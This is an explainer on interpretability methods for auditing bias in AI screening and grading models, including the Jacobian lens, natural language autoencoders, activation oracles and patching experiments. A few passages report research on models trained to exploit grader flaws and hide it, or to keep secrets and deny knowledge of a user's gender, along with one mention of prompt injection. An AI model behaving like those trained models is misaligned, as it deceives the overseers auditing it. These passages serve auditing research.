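The Jacobian lens (J-lens) uses the model's own vocabulary in place of a learned set of features. It starts from the question of what the model would become more likely to say, now or later, if an activation changed slightly. *Verbalizable Representations* gives the procedure. The researchers make a tiny change to one number in the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and measure how much each number at the final layer changes, at that position and every later one. Doing this for every number in the activation gives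 a table of effects, which mathematicians call a Jacobian. The researchers then average the tables over positions and over 1,000 ordinary prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the activation at the final layer and position t′. The effect in one prompt depends on what the model is doing there. Averaging over many prompts mostly cancels these prompt-specific effects and leaves the general tendency of a pattern in the activations to make the model say a certain word. For a model with 5,000 numbers per activation, each layer's table has 25 million entries, but the researchers need to compute it only once.

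To read an activation, they multiply it by the table, rescale it, and apply the matrix W_U, which the model itself uses at the top layer to score every token in its vocabulary:

readout = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities are the readout for that layer and position.

An older tool, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by J and applies W_U to the middle layers directly. This works only if all layers store a concept along the same direction. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and W_U scores "woman" by the first and "team" by the second. At a middle layer the activation is (1, 2), so the logit lens ranks "team" first. If the later layers swap the two numbers, J includes that swap and turns the activation into (2, 1). Without the rescaling, W_U then gives "woman" a probability of 73 per cent and "team" 27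 per cent.

For J. Moreno's résumé, the J-lens would return a ranked list of words for every token at every layer, or 24,000 lists if the résumé has 600 tokens and the model has 40 layers. An auditor could search them for words about people that appear nowhere in the résumé, such as "immigrant" or "mother", or compare the rankings between the two copies in a matched pair. The useful lists come from the middle layers, because those from roughly the first third are noisy and those from the last few mostly show the next word the model will produce.

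The lists could suggest something an investigator hadn't considered. For example, when Claude read some suspicious search results, the lens showed that it had internally flagged them as a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model's behaviour. People usually look for this kind of suspicion in the model's reply, but a hiring system's reply wouldn't reveal it if the system answered only "yes" or "no".

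The basic lens finds only concepts that match a single token. "Immigrant" may be one token, but "first in her family to attend college" is not. A word can also be ambiguous, so "white" in a readout could refer to race or colour. Anthropic's researchers have tried extending the lens to longer phrases.

A more serious limitation for an audit is that the J-lens shows only what the model is disposed to put into words. Anthropic's researchers found that most of what a model represents lies outside what the lens shows, and that a model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences when they suppress the part it does show. For example, Claude kept writing in Spanish after they swapped "Spanish" for "French". If a screener has learned to score certain kinds of résumé lower just as automatically, the lens might show no sign of it.

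Anthropic asked an outside researcher to review the work publicly. The reviewer concluded that the J-lens is clearly useful for forming hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and expected it to miss some concepts and produce false positives. The reviewer considered it about as useful as an autoencoder. The J-lens needs fewer resources and involves fewer choices, while an autoencoder probably captures more of the important concepts along with many unimportant ones. The reviewer also expected the J-lens's errors to matter more when someone uses its directions to edit a model, because an edit based on an imprecise direction removes only part of the concept and disturbs other things.

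The reviewer's team built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 prompts. A rough version for a model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight high-end chips. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole phrase, so the lens could find concepts that would take several words in English. On ambiguous lines of text, it listed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean".

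### Describing an activation in sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) get around the single-word limit by having a language model describe the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them in May 2026. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short pieces of text about it. The reconstructor receives only that text and tries to calculate the original activation from it. Training makes the difference as small as possible:

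loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, V(h) is the verbalizer's text and R is the reconstructor. The reconstructor is trained directly to reduce its error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, without labels for what the activation means. It writes several descriptions, each rewarded with the negative of its reconstruction error, and training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely.

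The researchers report how much the descriptions preserve as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Each was trained on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

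The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text turned into garbled strings that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary text, and in later training they penalized the verbalizer for straying far from that style.

For J. Moreno's résumé, an NLA might return a few lines about an upcoming verdict on a job application from an athletic woman with bookkeeping experience. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing all 600 positions would produce 300,000 tokens. An auditor would more likely describe only the name, a few key lines and the last position. Training also takes a lot of compute. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Published NLAs exist for four open models, the largest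 being Llama 3.3 70B.

### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

The case closest to a hiring audit began with a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for one conversation that ended in Russian and found that the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model was about to use and rarely named any other foreign language.

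This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The model had inferred national background from faint cues and acted on it, which nobody had thought to test for.

The researchers also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into changes in the model's activations. While Claude was writing a couplet, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, subtracted the reconstruction of the original text from that of the edited text, and added the difference to the activation. About half the time, the couplet then ended in a word that fitted the edit, such as "mouse" or "house".

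In tests with known answers, such as whether the descriptions revealed a user's gender or occupation, scores generally improved as training progressed. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83 to 86 per cent on a general classification test. The researchers note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all these tests, so the scores show that the descriptions contain information, but not that they add anything to the text.

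A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that grade models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal this. Automated auditors with an NLA could identify this underlying cause of the model's behavior without seeing its training data. Autoencoders did not reliably help, and they had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the common cause. NLAs trained on a later layer showed the model's individual quirks but not what linked them.

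The descriptions often contain false details. In one case, the text was about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the description named a chronicle the text didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and statements repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. If descriptions of J. Moreno's résumé repeatedly refer to a woman, and one adds that she is a nurse from Manila, the auditor should give more weight to "woman" than to "nurse" or "Manila".

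### What reconstruction fails to check

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the training signal doesn't test whether a description is a true account of what the activation does. A successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation. When an edit to the description changes the model's behaviour, as with the mouse, the activation has some causal role, but it could represent a belief, an instruction or a tendency to produce certain words.

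*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that supports this objection. The descriptions identified their activations perfectly. But when one claim in a description was replaced with a fluent falsehood, the test for telling the true description from the false one had an AUC of only 0.60, little better than guessing. Changing one word moved the reconstructed activation by 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already 22 degrees from the true activation. Replacing "woman" with "man" might therefore barely affect the reconstruction, even though an auditor needs that word to be right.

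More training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied open models from three families and found that descriptions became better at predicting behaviour but also gained unsupported details. They kept most of the improvement and slowed the growth of false details by training for descriptions that distinguish whole ranges of possible activations instead of reproducing a single one.

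Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried a more direct remedy. Near the end of training, they had another language model reward claims that the text supported and penalize those it contradicted. This made the checkable claims more accurate with little loss elsewhere. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Neither version directly checks claims about what the model has inferred, because the text can't confirm or refute them.

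### Do the descriptions add anything to the text?

A verbalizer is a language model, so it can make its own inferences. If an activation contains enough information to recover the phrase "captain of the women's rugby team", the verbalizer could infer that the applicant is a woman even if the screener never did.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found evidence of this in two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary model without further training, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. The researchers used questions such as which currency a country uses, and compared both methods with a model that was given the text but no activations. With Llama 3, the text-only model was right 64 per cent of the time, the same as LIT and well ahead of Patchscopes at 38 per cent.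 With Ministral, it beat both methods.

They then trained another model to recover the input text from activations alone. For most question types, answers based on the recovered text were about as good as LIT's. In a further test, they used a describing model that had knowledge the model under study lacked, and its answers often came from its own knowledge. In a bias audit, the same error could lead auditors to mistake the describing model's stereotypes for the screener's.

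These tests predate NLAs, and an NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, so the verbalizer's knowledge is closer to the model's. Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs directly on three attributes: bloggers' ages, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of people writing essays in English. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B about each attribute in 32 wordings. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate when given the NLA's descriptions of a few of its activations than when given the text. This suggests the model had inferred these attributes but couldn't report them reliably when asked.

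Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than either when given only the text. A hiring auditor can therefore have a strong model read applications and list what they reveal, such as an applicant's native language. This is cheaper and probably more accurate than describing a small screener's activations, but it wouldn't show what the screener itself inferred.

Descriptions are weaker evidence about why a model gave a particular answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a marker on the wrong option, and used the descriptions to judge whether the marker had caused each mistake. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and better versions of the NLA didn't raise them. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others, which found that several ways of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript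 alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. To find out whether a different name would change the verdict, an auditor should change the name and run the model again.

Describing the difference between two activations is a variation that may suit matched pairs. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations for single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions named the expected fourth word, and they almost never mentioned the word subtracted. The researchers also used differences to compare a model with retrained versions of itself, and recovered most of the secret words hidden in the retrained versions. An auditor could describe the activation for Tamika Williams's résumé minus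 the one for Todd Baker's. Nobody has shown that this works for pairs of applicants, where most of the difference may be the names.

They also found that an NLA usually still works on a lightly retrained version of its original model, although its accuracy dropped noticeably for the largest model. A firm that has adapted an open model for hiring may therefore not need to train its own NLA.

### Asking an activation a question

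Activation oracles are models that answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question in ordinary English. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation under study, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added activation the same length as the oracle's own activation, so activations from different sources have a similar influence. An auditor could insert the activations from J. Moreno's résumé and ask the oracle, "What is this applicant's family situation?"

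Unlike an NLA, an oracle needs training examples with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million. Some asked about instructions the model had received, some were yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and some required the oracle to reproduce the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 hours on one high-end chip for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B, far less than training an NLA.

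They tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One kind of model had learned the user's gender, adapted its answers to it, and denied knowing it. Another guided users towards a secret word without saying it. The oracles did better than earlier methods of reading internals on all three kinds of secret tested. They were right about the secret word only 21 per cent of the time, but the best earlier method of this kind was right 4 per cent of the time.

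The question can also suggest the answer. If an auditor asks whether the applicant is an immigrant, the oracle may give a plausible answer based little on the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles and found that simple changes in wording raised or lowered their scores by about 10 per cent. They found an oracle's fabrications harder to recognize than an NLA's, because the oracle can build a story around the question. For the same reason, they consider an unprompted mention stronger evidence, as when the NLA mentioned that the user was Russian without being asked.

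### Which tool to use

The best tool depends on how much the auditor already suspects and on whether a trained version exists for the screener.

| The auditor wants to know | Tool to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model infers a trait the auditor can name and label | A probe | It learns the task from the text by itself |
| What else changes inside the model when the name changes | Autoencoder features, compared across matched pairs | Wrong labels and missing features |
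| What the model has concluded about a few puzzling applicants | J-lens | It misses phrases and automatic habits |
| The same, when one word isn't enough | NLA | Invented details |
| The answer to one specific question, without labelled examples | Activation oracle | The question suggests the answer |

For the bookkeeping firm's screener, the auditor could start with the 42 pairs in which only the man got an interview. The J-lens takes little enough compute to run on all 84 résumés, along with some pairs in which both applicants got an interview, for comparison. Suppose "mother" ranks highly for 20 of the 42 women who were turned down and for almost none of those who got an interview, although no résumé mentions children. The auditor can then run an NLA at the positions where "mother" ranked highly, without asking it about children, to see whether the descriptions also refer to a parent.

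Agreement between the two would be encouraging, but it wouldn't be independent confirmation, because both depend on how the same model turns activations into words. A better check is to write new résumés, add a line about a parents' association to half of them, train a probe for parenthood on these, and apply it to résumés that the search didn't use. The auditor should also rerun the outcome audit on copies of résumés that differ only in that line. If the probe separates the rejected women from the others and the line lowers the interview rate, the auditor has a specific inference to investigate. If neither happens, "mother" was probably a false lead, and the auditor should report how many other words the search turned up before the auditor settled on that one.

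## Testing whether an inference changes the decision

Suppose résumés headed "Julia Moreno" get fewer interviews than the same résumés headed "James Moreno", and a probe shows the screener infers that Julia is a woman. That inference may still not cause the gap. To find out, the auditor can change the inferred sex inside the model, leave everything else alone, and see whether the decision changes.

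### Patching one value in a matched pair

Patching copies an activation, or part of one, from the run on one input into the run on another. With a matched pair, it takes three runs:

1. The auditor runs James's copy of the résumé and saves the activation at one layer and position, say layer 20 at the last token.
2. The auditor runs Julia's copy and records the decision margin.
3. The auditor runs Julia's copy again, pauses at layer 20, replaces her value along the gender direction with James's, and lets the remaining layers compute the answer.

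Suppose each activation has two numbers and the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier probe example. Julia's activation is (4, 7), which gives a value of 8 along that direction. James's is (5, 0), which gives 3. The patched activation is

(4, 7) + (3 − 8) × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 3)

The patched activation has James's value of 3 along the gender direction and keeps the rest of Julia's activation. If the margin now matches James's, the decision follows the gender value. Copying James's whole activation would also copy anything else the model inferred from his name, such as his age. Even the narrower swap may change age as well as gender, because the gender direction may partly encode age.

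Researchers sometimes replace an activation with zero or an average. *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that they usually prefer a value from a contrasting input because it keeps the model's activations within their normal range and should reverse the prediction.

Steering and erasure use the same arithmetic with different values. The table shows what each does to Julia's activation.

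| Edit | Value along the gender direction | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | (4, 7) |
| Patching, with James's value | 3 | (1, 3) |
| Erasure, with the midpoint between the groups | 3.9 | (1.54, 3.72) |
| Steering, by subtracting 20 times the direction | −12 | (−8, −9) |

Erasure gives every applicant the same value along a direction, so later layers can no longer use that direction to distinguish the groups. Steering shifts the activation by an amount the researcher chooses, which can move it outside the range that real résumés produce. If men's résumés give values around 1.4 and steering pushes the value to −12, which no real résumé comes near, the model may respond in ways it never does to an actual applicant.

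### Four claims about a feature

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) separates four claims that researchers often treat as one and explains what evidence each one needs. The table applies these claims to a gender feature in the bookkeeping firm's screener.

| Claim | Meaning for the screener | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature differs between women's and men's résumés | The difference appears on new résumés, at a layer and position fixed in advance |
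| Control | Pushing the feature changes decisions | The effect at a known value, compared with the values that real résumés produce |
| Sufficiency | A woman's ordinary value is enough to produce the penalty | The share of the gap that appears when the auditor copies that value into a man's run |
| Use | The penalty depends on the feature | The share of the gap that disappears when the auditor takes the value away, or that returns when the auditor restores it |

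Che and Li tested these claims on two features that Javier Ferrando and colleagues published in 2025. The features come from a sparse autoencoder for Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. One is active on the names of films, songs, cities and basketball players that the model knows facts about, and the other is active on names it doesn't know. Ferrando's team found that strengthening the second feature made the model decline to answer questions. One could reasonably infer that the model uses this feature to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

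Both features distinguished known from unknown names on 800 names held back for testing, with an AUC of 0.87 for the known-name feature and 0.75 for the unknown-name feature. Che and Li also tested whether the unknown-name feature controls the model's decision to answer. They asked 400 questions about unknown names and added the feature's direction at every token from the name to the end of the prompt, which raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 per cent.

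They then tested whether the feature has any effect at the strengths it normally reaches. On 400 new questions, they edited the feature only at the last token of the name. The model declined 37.0 per cent of the questions without an edit and 38.5 per cent when they set the feature to 15.5, near the top of its ordinary range. This 1.5-point rise was too small to distinguish from zero. When they set the feature to 117.8, the level reached in the earlier steering, the model declined 49.0 per cent, 12 points more than without an edit. The feature never exceeded 31.7 on any of these questions without an edit.

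The 1.5 points can fairly be compared with the 12 because those edits differ only in strength. The rise from 33 to 79 per cent isn't comparable with either, since it came from different questions and from edits to many more tokens.

A weak result could mean the test can't detect effects at natural strength, so Che and Li also tried a direction for refusing instructions. Setting it to its average value on refused prompts raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts.

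Another experiment compared common and rare names for the same thing. The model answered questions about "Battlefield Play4Free" more accurately than questions about "BFP4F", the game's abbreviation. Over 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole activation from the common name's run into the rare name's run recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none. The activation at that token therefore contained the helpful information, but the known-name feature didn't carry it, even though its label fit.

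By these standards, Ahsan and Wallace found evidence of control when they strengthened a race feature in clinical tasks and saw an effect. Switching such features off is closer to a test of use, and doing so barely changed realistic decisions.

### Installation and removal

To measure sufficiency and use, Che and Li take pairs of inputs and swap natural values between them in both directions. The input that shows the behaviour is the target, and its partner is the comparison. In the hiring example, Julia's copy is the target because it shows the penalty, and James's is the comparison.

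installation fraction = (change in the comparison's result when it gets the target's value) / (natural gap)

removal fraction = (change in the target's result when it gets the comparison's value) / (natural gap)

Suppose James's margin is 0.6 and Julia's is −0.2, a natural gap of 0.8. When the auditor copies Julia's gender value into James's run, his margin falls to 0.0, so the installation fraction is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Copying James's value into Julia's run raises her margin to 0.2, so the removal fraction is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. At that layer and position, Julia's gender value is enough to produce three-quarters of the penalty in James's run, and half of the penalty in her own run depends on it.

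With many pairs, Che and Li divide the average change by the average gap, because a single pair with a gap near zero would give a meaningless ratio.

Toy screener B scores applicants as q + 0.5g − 1, so two applicants with q = 1.2, one with g = 1 and the other with g = −1, get 0.7 and −0.3. Swapping g moves either score by 1.0, the whole natural gap, so both fractions are 1.

Screener C adds 0.5g at one step and subtracts it at a later one, so both applicants get 0.2. The natural gap is zero, and dividing by it is impossible. Che and Li run their tests only when the data show a real gap, which would exclude C. An auditor who patched C anyway could get a dramatic result. If the auditor changes g from +1 to −1 in the first step only, the score becomes

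1.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.8

The applicant loses the interview, although C treats the groups equally in ordinary use.

Screener D shows a different limit, because its probe for the group picks up club membership instead. Swapping that value between a member and a non-member moves the score by 1.0, so both fractions are again 1. They show that the decision uses the value, but not what the value stands for. A matched pair that differs only in the name would reveal the mistake, because the value would be the same in both runs, leaving nothing to swap.

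### Why the two fractions can disagree

Che and Li measured the fractions for the two published features and for three other representations. Two of these are directions that distinguish unknown names from known ones, one in Gemma and one in Llama 3.1 8B. Che and Li calculated each as a difference between averages. The third is a set of 147 grammar features in a very small model, Pythia 70M, for whether a verb should be singular or plural, as in "the nurse is" and "the nurses are". They tested this set on 232 pairs built from nouns that had not been used to find the features.

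| What they swapped | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |

The grammar features explain nearly all of the behaviour, while the two published features explain little of it. With 148 pairs, none of the published features' four fractions is clearly different from zero.

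The results for the two directions are odd. In Llama, copying in the direction's value produces nearly the whole behaviour, but removing it changes almost nothing. A model that holds the same information in two places could behave like this. For example, a screener might store "woman" twice and apply a penalty if either copy is present. Installing one copy in James's run would produce the full penalty, so the installation fraction would be 1. Removing one copy from Julia's run would leave the other, so the removal fraction would be 0. If the screener applied the penalty only when both copies were present, the fractions would be 0 and 1, and Gemma's results lean that way.

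If a gender direction in a hiring model behaved like Llama's, an auditor could use it to create the penalty, but trying to fix the model by neutralizing the direction at that layer and position would barely reduce the penalty for women who apply.

### Downstream rescue

Che and Li's third measure can detect that a model uses a feature even when removing the feature does not reveal it. The researcher makes an edit early in the model that changes both the feature and the behaviour. With that edit still in place, the researcher restores the feature to its natural value at a later layer and measures how much of the original behaviour returns.

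rescue fraction = (behaviour regained by restoring the feature) / (behaviour lost to the early edit)

In the Llama experiment, the model declined to answer 299 of 400 questions about unknown names. Che and Li edited layer 12 so that the names looked known, and the number fell to 249. When they restored the direction at layer 15, it rose to 262. This recovered 13 of the 50 lost refusals, a rescue fraction of 0.26.

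In the screener that stores "woman" twice, an early edit could clear both copies and remove the penalty. Restoring one copy would then bring back the whole penalty, a rescue fraction of 1, even though removing one copy alone gave a removal fraction of 0. Che and Li therefore take the larger of the two fractions as their measure of use. Llama's direction scores 0.26, compared with 0.95 for the grammar features.

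Removal tests may underestimate how much a model relies on an inference. Earlier studies by Thomas McGrath and colleagues and by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found that when researchers disable one part of a model, later parts can compensate. Che and Li think this could explain Llama's small removal effect and the weak rescues in both models. A low removal fraction is therefore poor evidence that a hiring model doesn't use an inference, unless the auditor has also looked for that inference elsewhere in the model.

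### Results that depend on where and how the edit happens

Che and Li found that installing the refusal direction at one token had a strong effect, but removing it there lowered refusals by only 6 points, compared with 45 when they removed it at every layer and token. In a résumé, the information that an applicant is a woman may sit at the name, the pronouns, the sports team and the final token at once, so an auditor who edits that information only at the name could badly underestimate its effect.

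Che and Li also found that the result depends on how they set the grammar features. One method adds each feature's direction to the residual stream, and the other searches for a change that makes the autoencoder's feature values exactly match the requested ones. The exact method did worse, with an installation fraction of 0.80 instead of 0.95 and a rescue fraction of 0.56 instead of 0.88. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the autoencoder's feature values, so a closer match in those values doesn't guarantee a closer match in what the layers receive.

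With both methods, the model preferred the right verb in about 99 per cent of pairs. They differed only in the gap between the scores for the two verbs, where the exact method's average error was 1.48 and the other method's was 0.60. A hiring auditor who counts only changed decisions could miss the same kind of error.

A patch can also activate a route that the model doesn't normally use, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for James and −1 for Julia, but no later layer uses it. Later layers add the second to the margin, but it is 0 for every real résumé. A direction halfway between the two, (0.71, 0.71), separates the men from the women perfectly. Patching James's value along that direction into Julia's run changes her activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which raises her margin by 1.

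The auditor copied a natural value and still got a false result. Copying James's whole activation, (1, 0), would have exposed the error, because the margin wouldn't have changed. Makelov's team found this problem inside feed-forward layers and argued that the residual stream, where Che and Li made their edits, is less prone to it. Che and Li still warn that a feature's natural values, combined with the rest of an activation, can create a state that no real input produces.

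The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) explains what such evidence can support. If a patch changes Julia's verdict, the auditor can say that this edit would have changed this decision. An average over 1,500 pairs supports a claim about the edit's effect on résumés and prompts of that kind. Neither result shows that the auditor has found the only mechanism, or that the effect would hold for a new prompt.

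### Tracing gender bias through GPT-2

Researchers were patching models to study bias well before they had feature catalogues. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) borrowed a method from medicine. A drug may affect a patient directly, and also indirectly, by causing headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin. The paper treated parts of a language model as intermediate steps, like the aspirin. This is easier to test in a model than in a drug trial, because a researcher can run the same sentence with and without a change but can't both treat and not treat the same patient.

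Their main model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Given "The nurse said that", it gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find which parts of the model were responsible for the change, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set selected neurons to the values those neurons had taken for "man". They also changed "nurse" to "man" while holding the neurons at their values for "nurse".

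About 4 per cent of the neurons were enough to reproduce the full effect. Attention heads, the units that move information between positions, were tested on sentences about people in different occupations, in which the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing them all.

Changing neurons together also had a much larger effect than changing them separately. In the small GPT-2, the effects of changing neurons one at a time added up to 4.0, while changing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3 on the same scale. An auditor who tests components one at a time and finds only tiny effects could therefore miss a large joint effect.

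The concentration in a few heads appeared across GPT-2 models of different sizes and in two other models that predict the next word. It was less consistent in BERT-type models, which fill in missing words. The neuron results varied more between models. The experiment also measured more than bias. "Man" is male by definition, so a model with no stereotypes about nurses should still prefer "he" after "the man said that". The neurons that Vig and colleagues found therefore carry information about gender, only part of which is bias.

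### Connections that change with the wording

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, studied edges, the connections through which one component passes information to another, in Llama 2 and two sizes of GPT-2. They gave the models sentences such as "Afghan people are so" and measured the probability of positive words among the ten most likely continuations. They ranked the edges with a fast approximation to patching, then replaced the values on the top 400 to 3,000, depending on the model, with values from a sentence about Emirati people, for whom they had found no bias. For gender, they used the neutral word "broadcaster". The table shows how much their measure of bias changed.

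| Sentence | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan people are so | −36% | +9% | −9% |
| As expected, Afghan people are so | −30% | −71% | −35% |
| The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded | −22% | −3% | −29% |
| The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised | −20% | −1% | −25% |

The measure usually fell, though by widely varying amounts, and it rose once. The edit also damaged other abilities. In the small GPT-2, the edit for the first sentence cut performance by 23 per cent on a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical and 20 per cent on a test of finding names in text. In Llama 2, the losses were at most about 7 per cent.

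The important edges didn't transfer well. A sentence about nationality shared few of its top edges with the same sentence beginning "As expected", though the top edges for the two gender sentences overlapped substantially. Training the models further on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the bias, also changed the top edges. A firm that adapts an open model for hiring can't assume that a published list of biased components still applies to its version.

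Their measure totals the probability of positive or male words and doesn't compare one group with another, so an edit that made the model less positive about everyone would lower the total without making the model any fairer.

### Gender in search rankings

Search models decide which documents a person finds first, and a recruiter may use one to find candidates. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) examines five small models that score how well a document matches a query. The data covered 118 searches, with documents in male, female and neutral versions, such as an article on why nursing is a great career for men, for women or "for You". Neutral versions tended to score highest, followed by male and then female ones.

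Using ordinary patching, the researchers found that the difference was already present in the lists of numbers that the models look up for words like "men" and "women". They then traced its route from there with path patching, which takes four runs. In the first two, they run each document and save the activations. In the third, they run the lower-scoring document again with one component's output copied from the other document, and record how this changes a chosen later component. In the fourth, they insert only that recorded change. Any resulting change in the score must have come through the route between the two components.

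In four of the models, the effect ran through a few attention heads in the last layers, while in the fifth it was spread over more heads. Replacing the output of these heads with their average shrank the gaps between versions, most of all between the male and female ones. Chen and colleagues show this in charts but give no overall percentage.

The replacement didn't help the pairs with the largest gaps between a gendered and a neutral version. In these pairs, the query also contained the neutral word, as in "when is a partner too tall?", so a document containing "partner" matched its wording better. The heads respond to both gender and matching words, so disabling them to remove the bias could make the search worse.

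The researchers also steered the models at both ends of the route. At the final heads, steering one way favoured female versions and the other way favoured male ones. At the word level, steering in either direction shrank the gaps, and they couldn't rule out that the edit was only adding noise. They tested all of this on one data set, so it is unclear whether the same heads matter for other searches, let alone for résumés.

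### Models that grade other people's answers

Many firms use language models to grade written answers, including those of job applicants. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside such a model when an irrelevant cue lowers a grade. The researchers took 4,500 answers to questions from nine standard tests and added cues such as a note that 87 per cent of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. Seven models then graded the answers from 1 to 10.

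Negative cues lowered the average grade in all seven models, by 0.36 of a point for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Some cues concerned the writer's identity. In Llama 3.1 8B, notes meant to be favourable, such as one attributing the answer to an LGBTQ+ advocate, lowered grades by 0.19 on average.

Xu and colleagues calculated a direction in Llama's activations for each kind of cue, using cases in which the grade had dropped by at least two points. Adding the direction to the activation for an answer without the cue lowered its grade, and subtracting it from the activation for an answer with the cue moved the grade back towards its original level. For three kinds of cue, subtraction closed 52 to 62 per cent of the gap between the biased and original grades. On cases they hadn't used to calculate the direction, it closed 45 to 54 per cent. Asking a language model to rewrite the answer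 without the cue closed only 9 to 15 per cent.

The controls are good. Random directions of the same strength had between a sixth and an eleventh of the effect of the right direction. The direction for a different cue had about half the effect, so the directions are partly specific to each cue and partly shared. On three tests not used to find the directions, a simple classifier using them predicted which grades would drop with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read the text. This shows that the directions carry over as predictors, but not that steering would work equally well on those tests.

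Xu and colleagues call their result sufficiency, but in Che and Li's terms it is control. Xu and colleagues set the strength of each edit by searching for the largest effect that kept the grades valid and roughly in order, rather than using the values that marked answers naturally produce. They acknowledge that the cues may not normally lower grades through this direction, and that testing this would require path patching. An auditor of a firm's grading model could begin by replacing the value in the run on each marked copy with the natural value from its unmarked answer, which would give a removal fraction.

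## Fair decisions with race still represented inside: a mortgage study

Patching requires a gap to explain, such as the one between Julia's interviews and James's. But in May 2026 Tripathy and Buckmann, two researchers at the Bank of England, reported that Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-12B approved mortgages for Black and white applicants at the same rate. They also found that its activations differed by race, and that pushing them along this difference reversed its decisions. They concluded that a model can have a hidden bias even when its decisions are fair. If they are right, a lender's model could pass every test of its decisions and still be unsafe to use.

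### The same verdict under either name

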